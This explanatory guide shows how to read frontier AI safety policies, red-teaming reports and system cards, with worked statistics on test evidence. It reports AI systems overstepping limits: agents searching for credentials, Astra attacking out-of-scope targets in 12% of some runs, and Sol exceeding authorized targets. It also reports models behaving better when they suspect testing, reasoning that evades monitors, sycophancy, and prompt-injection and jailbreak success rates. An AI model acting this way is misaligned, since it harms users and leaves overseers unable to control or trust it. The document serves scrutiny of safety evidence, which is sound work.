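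Reaching this level has an unusually strong consequence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached it, to give the company time to work out further protections. Because the duty to pause begins when a model reaches the threshold, the exact wording of OpenAI's announcements matters. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated on 7 August only that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and OpenAI declared it met on 1 September. A reader should check whether a duty begins when a company can't exclude a danger or only when it confirms one. The 2025 revision also contains an exception under which OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

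Google DeepMind's weapons threshold is harder to test. A model reaches it if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. An uplift study could supply part of the evidence, but someone would have to convert better scores in the study into a greater chance of an attack. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, the additional expected harm would be ten deaths a year. The quoted wording alone doesn't make clear whether the company should judge severity by those ten expected deaths or by the 10,000 people an attack would kill.

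If a model reaches this level, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable), and its governance body must accept the remaining risk before any outside release. Readers can in principle check this, because the release date is public. For misuse risks, however, the rule on deployment safeguards doesn't apply to internal use or further development.

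Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise promise. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new monitoring that samples every token (the pieces of text that a model processes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Constantin reported that the monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing power and is now mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on OpenAI's most capable models. This is more specific than most of what the three policies contain. But only OpenAI or someone with access to its systems can see whether the monitor is running, and OpenAI made the promise in an announcement, which it can replace with a new one.

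### How twelve policies scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared twelve companies' policies with risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so that others could check the scoring. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

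They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the policy | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The four ceilings average 53.75%, which fits an overall score that weights the four parts equally. The largest gap is in governance, where companies could copy much from one another and from older industries without waiting for new science. For example, the median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reach only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because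 they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Weights can have a large effect on such scores. Suppose one criterion makes up 85% of a subscore, and a company gets 25% on it and zero on the rest. Its subscore is 0.85 × 25%, or about 21%. Full marks on all the other criteria would raise that to about 36%, while getting 50% on the main criterion instead would raise it to 42.5%. Someone who gave the smaller criteria more weight could score the same policy quite differently.

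The scores also measure what a company has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they assess whether a commitment is present and not how good it is, and that scoring takes subjective judgment. A score could therefore overstate or understate how carefully a company tests its models. The 54% is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because each practice exists somewhere but no company has shown that it can carry out all of them together. The assessment dates from December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

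### The dispute over changeable promises

Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Under the current text, Anthropic commits in two situations to delaying a model that crosses the AI research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments.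 It will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. The policy says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but an outsider could hardly ever show that it had failed to consider it.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Changing the promise early and openly has some merit, since a company that keeps a promise it expects to break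 under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it.

The objection is that a commitment to pause is most valuable when keeping it means giving something up, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to give anything up. Stelling and colleagues had already warned, about several companies' policies, that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the companies' standards weaken together. Suppose three companies each release a model that gives a terrorist the same help. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, because the terrorist could use either of the others. The terrorist still gets the help, and no company has to take responsibility for it. The same problem applies to OpenAI, which makes an exception for rival releases, and to Google DeepMind, which is willing to count weaker protections on other public models in favour of its own release.

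Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If the company relies on the marginal risk argument when the industry's overall risk is high, its report must compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. The report must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. These rules make a weak argument easier to spot, but they don't require the company to stop.

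Events in August 2026 showed that a written pause commitment can be a poor guide to what a company does. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety. That same month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models and evidence, so the contrast doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. But a reader has to judge Anthropic's decision by the arguments in the report, because the policy no longer contains a rule that would settle the matter.

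Readers can still use public criticism to hold Anthropic to its policy, but mostly on procedure. They can check whether a risk report appeared within six months of the last one, whether it covers every publicly deployed model, and whether it marks its redactions. Anthropic has also promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year, and to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes. It calls the goals in its separate Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments, though it says it will grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal simply because it couldn't meet it.

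It is less clear whether a court could enforce any of this. California can penalize a company for failing to follow its published framework, but Anthropic says that it addresses legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore carry no legal penalty. Readers can check whether the compliance framework makes the same promise.

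## Reading a red-teaming report

One confirmed example in a red-teaming report proves that a failure is possible, but a report of no failures is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, warns that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A reader therefore has to judge how likely the testers were to find any flaws that existed.

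### Who tests and who publishes

A company's own red team usually has the widest access. It can test a model early in development and work with material that the company won't show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. But it works for the company that wants to release the model, and the company chooses which findings to publish.

Contracted experts bring knowledge that a company's staff may lack, for example in medicine, law or regional politics. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also argues that outside testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Some conflict of interest remains, because the company still picks the testers and usually writes up the results. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), many red-teaming campaigns take place in private and produce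 only terse summaries in system cards.

Government institutes publish under their own names. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, often gets access to models before launch and reports its results on its website. Independent groups, such as university researchers and security firms, also publish their own reports, but they mostly attack the version that any customer can use. If an attack fails, they may have learned more about the company's filters than about the model behind them. Some security firms also sell protection against the kinds of attack they report.

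Open contests offer prizes to anyone who can break a model. A large crowd can try more ideas than a small team, though the organizers may know little about the contestants' skills or how long they spent. Contestants also have little reason to look for problems that earn no prize.

One document, such as OpenAI's card for Astra, can contain several of these, so a reader should ask who ran the test behind each finding and who decided to publish the finding. The testers' contracts can affect who makes that decision.

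### How a campaign is set up

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran its external red-teaming campaigns as of November 2024. OpenAI first decides which dangers matter most for the model, then recruits testers with matching expertise. It gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and to misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first topics because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then narrow or widen the selection.

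OpenAI next chooses which version the testers get. Testing a version without safety measures lets developers see the model's capabilities and risks early, but that version is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what an attacker would face, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that protect the public product. Testing the public product is the most realistic option, but real attackers already have access to it by then.

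OpenAI gives testers open instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and specifies topics and attackers when it wants to check known ones. A programming interface lets testers send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what users would see. Testers record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why.

OpenAI then compares the findings with its rules for how the model should behave. Some findings are violations of an existing rule, while others show that OpenAI needs to write a rule for a situation it hasn't covered. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a safeguard against this and a test to detect it.

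Developers can also turn red-teaming findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers and had GPT-4 write many more like them. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote requests that broke the rules. Such a test is easy to rerun on each new version, but it covers only the kinds of problem that the original testers thought of.

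### What the report has to state

A reader needs to know a campaign's scope, the testers' skills, their hours and budget, the model version, whether the safeguards were on, the tools available, the definition of success, and the number of attempts, because a change in any of these can change the result. Companies often leave some out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no standards for disclosing such details. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, argues that companies still typically publish scores, summaries or selected examples without enough material for anyone to rerun the tests.

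**Scope** includes the exact instructions given to testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic and Meta, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used each of the 45 versions to make 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Human testers might respond differently, but two reports on the same model could disagree simply because their instructions were worded differently.

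The type of task matters even more. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 140 attempts in one set-up, but success rates of up to 100% against the same model in another set-up with different tasks and attacks.

**Skill and time** determine what testers can find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers ranged from casual online workers to security professionals, and had from thirty minutes to two weeks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours for the next. A team that stopped after an hour would probably have reported that it could not get around the newer models' rules.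 The time to the first success is therefore more informative than whether testers succeeded at all.

A report should identify the exact **model version** tested, because results can differ between versions with the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a few weeks apart and got stronger results from the later one. A report that named only "Mythos Preview" would be hard to compare with either set of results. The report should also state which **safeguards** were on, since a filter can hide what the model itself can do.

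**Tools and computing budget** matter most when the model carries out the attack itself. AISI limits each task in one set of cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI acknowledges that reporting only the limited result would have understated the model's ability.

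The **definition of success** depends partly on who or what judges the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. One team might count an attack as successful if any of 50 answers is harmful, while another judges a single answer. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, a mistake that a larger sample of patients or prompts wouldn't fix.

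A report that gives the **number of attempts** should also say what it counted as an attempt, such as a prompt or an answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader can work out the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine company disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

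### What a clean result is worth

If every attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n* once *n* reaches a few dozen. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

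With 100 failed attempts, the upper limit is about 3%. With 520, the size of one widely used set of harmful requests, it is about 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests, there is a 59% chance that a test of 520 requests will produce none.

The rule doesn't hold when an attacker adapts. A skilled human reads each refusal and changes the next attempt, so later attempts depend on earlier ones and don't have the same chance of success. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues that the whole campaign is then one trial, however many prompts it contains. With *n* = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, whereas dividing three by 100 prompts would give 3%. By this method, one failed campaign is therefore very weak evidence about whether a second team starting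 afresh would succeed.

Even fixed prompts are often less independent than they look, because people tend to write many variations on a few themes. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group are slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical), 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit roughly doubles, to about 1.1%.

A red-teaming campaign that fails to break a model can be strong evidence that the model is acceptably safe, if the company knows how well the same kind of campaign works on other models. In Kaur's example, testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. They are therefore nine times as likely to fail with the safe model (90% compared with 10%). If the company used fixed prompts instead, and the unsafe model failed on one in 1,000 and the safe one on one in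 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 in a row to provide equally strong evidence. But if the testers would break the safe model 85% of the time, and the unsafe one still 90% of the time, they would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail with the safe model.

A company can estimate the first of these rates by having the testers attack a model it already knows is vulnerable. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. A report that includes this rate deserves much more trust than one that only describes its testers as experts.

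### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI's cyber tests show how these questions apply to published numbers. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, in which the model attempts a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per run. Because it adapted within each run, each run counts as one trial, rather than each step.

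The intervals in the table are exact 95% intervals for the chance of completing a run, assuming that runs are independent.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | None; attempts not stated | – |
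| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

These runs don't establish that the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, even though it succeeded twice as often. The two intervals overlap widely, and both include every value from 26% to 65%. Intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically clear, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion here. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would divide the nine successes in the 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Had the results been 30 and 60 out of 100, the intervals would have been about 21–40% and 50–70%, and the improvement would have been clear.

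AISI also found that the later checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, which is further evidence that it was stronger. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many attempts the earlier checkpoint had. If it also had ten, a difference at least as large as zero successes versus three would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Both results favor the later checkpoint, so an improvement is likely, but ten runs per range are too few to show how large it was.

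The average number of steps completed gives a fuller picture than the number of completed runs alone, because a model that stops just short of the end still gets nearly full credit. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress through them. Step counts can also mislead. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so AISI cautioned that its failure didn't necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

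Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, is a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in "every completed run", so a reader should ask how many runs it didn't complete. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The five hours in the headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

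AISI described these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is partly reasonable, because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve its performance. But Help Net Security lists conditions that made the attack easier. No human or AI team responded to the intrusion, AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore a floor for what the models can do in the range as AISI ran it, with their safeguards off, but not for their success against a well-defended company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened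 organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### The missing comparison

Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming reports rarely show what motivated people could do without the model. An exercise typically ends when harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it or could have found it with a search engine. If a model gives a correct answer that is also in a public textbook, the testers have found a failure to refuse, but the model may have added little danger.

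The objection is strongest for tests of dangerous knowledge, especially in biology and chemistry. It is weaker for AISI's ranges, where the model does the work itself and the institute's estimate of 20 human hours gives a rough comparison. But AISI didn't measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker. OpenAI partly anticipates the problem by asking its expert testers where a model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in causing harm. Their answers are useful, but they are opinions about a difference that nobody has measured.

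Uplift studies directly measure how much a model helps people, usually by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone, which shows whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on its answers. They express uplift as the score with the model divided by the score without it, so 1 means no uplift.

A large study can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the company may have released a newer model. Small studies are quicker but often can't show whether a model helps people do the task. Among the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, an OpenAI study of biological threats had 100 participants, 25 in each group, and found an uplift of 1.15, which wasn't statistically significant. Another, on planning biological attacks, had 15 teams and found an uplift of 0.94, also not significant. Anthropic's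 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a significant uplift of 2.5 on a similar planning task but, according to the review, didn't give the number of participants.

Results can also differ between studies of the same model. The review lists two uplift figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, 2.1 from that model's system card and 1.5 from Anthropic's next card. Only the first was statistically significant. The participants, tasks and sample size of an uplift study need the same scrutiny as those of a red-teaming report.

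Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving money by using past studies to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new study only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passes a set level. They haven't yet shown that such predictions work. There are few past studies to learn from, and their methods differ widely, so a company that used this approach today would be relying on an untested forecast instead of a measurement.

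## Reading a system card

The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from September and October 2026, cover similar topics. But they arrange them so differently that a reader who looks in the wrong place may think a test is missing.

### Three arrangements of the same material

Anthropic puts most of its evidence in one document, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The card opens with the risks in the company's policy, then turns to cyberattacks, everyday requests and the model's behaviour as an agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools). Anthropic gives its overall judgment on misalignment separately, in its August 2026 Risk Report.

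OpenAI starts the Astra card with seven conclusions about the launch, then reports on everyday safety, jailbreaks, health, factual errors and alignment. The tests of whether Astra reaches the thresholds in OpenAI's policy come later. The first half covers how Astra treats teenagers in some detail, but a reader who stops there will learn little about the tests behind the model's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

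Google divides the material between a model card and a safety report. The model card covers training, intended uses, limitations and summary results. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives details on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, safeguards and loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI releases on his blog thezvi, puts the model card at 14 pages and the safety report at 217.

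| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | One system card | One system card, with its overview also published separately | Short model card and long safety report |
| What comes first | Risks named in the policy | Seven conclusions, then everyday safety | In the safety report, a summary and then the safeguards |
| Dangerous-capability tests | At the start | After the alignment sections | Safety report, from page 13 |
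| Misalignment | Card, with the overall judgment in the August Risk Report | Card | Safety report, from page 63 |

A long card gives a company room to explain its methods. Mowshowitz welcomed Google's 217 pages, and in *GPT 5.5* he had described OpenAI's shorter card for an earlier model as stingy. But he found scores in the Argon report that he could not interpret. Google also did not allot its pages by degree of danger. The report's contents list shows about eleven pages on whether Argon reached the manipulation threshold and about two on whether it reached the one for cyberattacks. Yet cyberattacks, unlike manipulation, are among the dangers for which Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a threshold.

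A card may also be short because the company put the content elsewhere. Readers of Google DeepMind's card for a smaller model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, have to go to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for the known limitations and the evaluation approach.

### What each part contains and leaves out

**Model identity and training** usually get little space. OpenAI describes Astra's training in a few sentences, which mention varied data, filtering and reinforcement learning but not how much computing power OpenAI used. Even basic facts can be wrong. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 said that Anthropic had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, when it had also trained on the public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set that Anthropic had not trained on, but early readers would have thought the model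 had seen less of the benchmark than it had.

**Everyday safety tests** cover subjects such as self-harm, violence and medical advice. OpenAI's main test uses difficult conversations based on real use, which the company chose because its existing models handled them badly. The scores can show that Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledges that they don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer.

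Scoring rules can decide which model comes first. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, OpenAI subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones, because a long answer has more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria. Before this adjustment, Astra scored 56.9, behind GPT-5.6 Terra at 58.7 and GPT-5.5 at 58.4. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, which is 240 below the threshold. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, that adds about 1.4 points and brings Astra to 58.3. Terra's longer answers lower its score to 57.0, and Astra ranks first. The adjustment is reasonable, and OpenAI prints both sets of scores, but a reader who sees only the final ranking won't know that it depends on the adjustment.

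Summaries can also hide a decline in some areas when others improve. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5's everyday safety "broadly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 5, the model it replaced. In long conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking people and on influence operations.

**Resistance to misuse** covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's automated injection attacks failed against Astra 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, so their success rate fell from about one in 27 queries to about one in 476. OpenAI's result is an average over single queries, so it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's figure for 15 attempts. Neither figure covers methods attackers invent after the release.

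**The alignment assessment** tests whether a model oversteps its instructions, deceives people or evades control. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 tasks that its coding agents had handled inside the company, and an AI monitor flagged bad behaviour. Serious flags fell by 53%, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. One kind of flag, for searching for credentials such as passwords, became more common.

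A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, though a model could suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning.

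**Dangerous-capability tests** are meant to show whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but the evidence is often a comparison with an older model. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help significantly with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Part of its reasoning is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of that model's weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had argued similarly that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* accepted the logic of such comparisons but objected that the autonomy tests were saturated, which left Anthropic relying on impressions. A reader who wants the original evidence has to look for it in the older model's card.

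Readers also need to compare the words used for risk levels from one card to the next. In July, Anthropic assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". By September it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", which appears to be an increase. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

**The section on safeguards** describes the protections and usually reports how well they resisted attack. Companies leave out details that would help an attacker, and sometimes details that would help a competitor. Mowshowitz found the account of how Argon's safeguards work too vague, and attributed this to trade secrets.

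**The release decision** often has no section of its own. A company may spread its reasons for the decision over an overview, a paragraph on safeguards and a remark about some other result. It seldom states what result would have stopped the release, or whether anyone inside the company argued against releasing the model.

### From the decision back to the tests

A reader without time for 200 pages can start from the decision and work backwards:

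1. Find the sentence in which the company states its decision.
2. Trace it back to the tests it relies on.
3. Check that the company tested the model it released.
4. Check whether the safeguards were on during the tests.
5. Note which older models the company compares the new one with, and whether they change from table to table.

The sentence may be in an unlikely place. In the Astra card, one of the plainest is in the section on monitorability, which is how well monitoring can detect a model's misbehaviour, particularly from its written reasoning. OpenAI found that detection had become substantially harder, but wrote that it was still confident in releasing Astra because the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Part of the evidence for that comes from the replayed coding tasks. That evidence also depends on monitorability, because OpenAI identified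 misbehaviour in the tasks by judging the model's written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Tracing a claim back to the system card also shows its caveats. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, so the post may have used a different effort setting. OpenAI also explains in the card that it chose the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark, planted two services as bait, and doesn't take a zero as proof that Astra would respect every boundary.

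It helps to keep reading after finding a test that supports the claim, because another test in the card may give a very different impression of the model. The same card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which put Astra in simulated hacking challenges and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute couldn't yet tell how much these results depended on Astra recognizing the simulation.

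The third check matters most when a company routes some requests to another model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The cyber scores in the card are still useful because they show what someone could do if the rerouting failed or Anthropic granted them wider access, but they don't describe what most customers get.

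The measured improvement between two models can depend on whether safeguards were on. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. Without the policy, Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, so Sol's rate was about 5.5 times Astra's. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Sol's was about 2.7 times Astra's. The comparison without the policy is a better measure of the models themselves, while the one with it is closer to what users will notice.

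The comparison model can change for an innocent reason. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, had no access to Sol's written reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's. Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on prompt injection, with Mythos 5.1 on biology and with Fable 5.1 on how robust its cyber safeguards are. Each choice makes some sense, since Opus 5 is the model customers are replacing and Mythos 5.1 is among the company's most capable. But a reader might want to know how Opus 5.5 compares with Fable 5.1 on prompt injection.

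### The procedure applied to Argon

The claim to trace here comes from the report's executive summary, which Mowshowitz quotes. Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its first critical level for help with cyberattacks, and that it has put mitigations in place so that Argon remains safe to use. This is a safeguard claim, but "approaching" leaves it unclear whether Google treated Argon as having reached only an alert threshold or the critical level itself, which would require a safety case. The answer should be in the conclusion of the cybersecurity section, on page 39.

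Two sets of tests in Google's report bear on the claim. Pages 33 to 39 describe tests of how dangerous Argon is at cyberattacks, including elicitation and outside testing, which show how much depends on the safeguards. Only the tests of the safeguards themselves, on pages 55 to 62, can show that they work. The cyber results start on page 56 for the safeguards' coverage and on page 60 for their resistance to jailbreaks.

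The word "unmitigated" partly answers the question about safeguards, because it means that Google's warning is about the model without them. It doesn't show which released version the jailbreak results describe. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September. The Indian Express reports in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* that it went first to trusted cyber defenders in a programme called Fairwind, and that paying customers would be next. If the defenders have looser filters than the public, a single jailbreak result can't describe both versions.

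The last check bears on Mowshowitz's complaint that Google switches between two older models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. He thinks the clearest case is the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. He also says the executive summary compares Argon with 3.1 Pro on forbidden content and with 3.8 Flash on prompt injection.

This shows that the comparison changes, but not that Google picked whichever model made Argon look better. Either model could be a fair choice, because 3.1 Pro, from February, belongs to a larger class of model and 3.8 Flash, from September, is more recent. To show that Google picked selectively, a reader would need a test on which it left out one of the two models and that model had beaten Argon. Until someone produces those scores, the claim is Mowshowitz's interpretation.

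The choice of comparison model can determine whether a result looks like an improvement. Suppose a new model flatters users in 12% of conversations, while an older large model did so in 20% and a more recent small one in 8%. The company can truthfully report a 40% reduction from the large model, although the new model's rate is 50% higher than the small one's. A table with all three rates would let readers see both comparisons. If the company leaves out one of the earlier models, readers can look for its rate in that model's own system card, provided that the company ran the same test and printed the actual rate.

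Even then, Sol's figures may differ between two cards, and this isn't necessarily a mistake. OpenAI warns that its results for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable because the tests and graders have changed.

### Outside the release

A card describes a model that the company has decided to release, but the company may have been using the model for some time, and it may never publish a card for a model it only uses internally. According to The Indian Express, Google said in its 30 September announcement that its engineers used Argon for daily tasks. The model card is dated 13 October, so Google was using Argon for at least 13 days before outsiders had a card to read.

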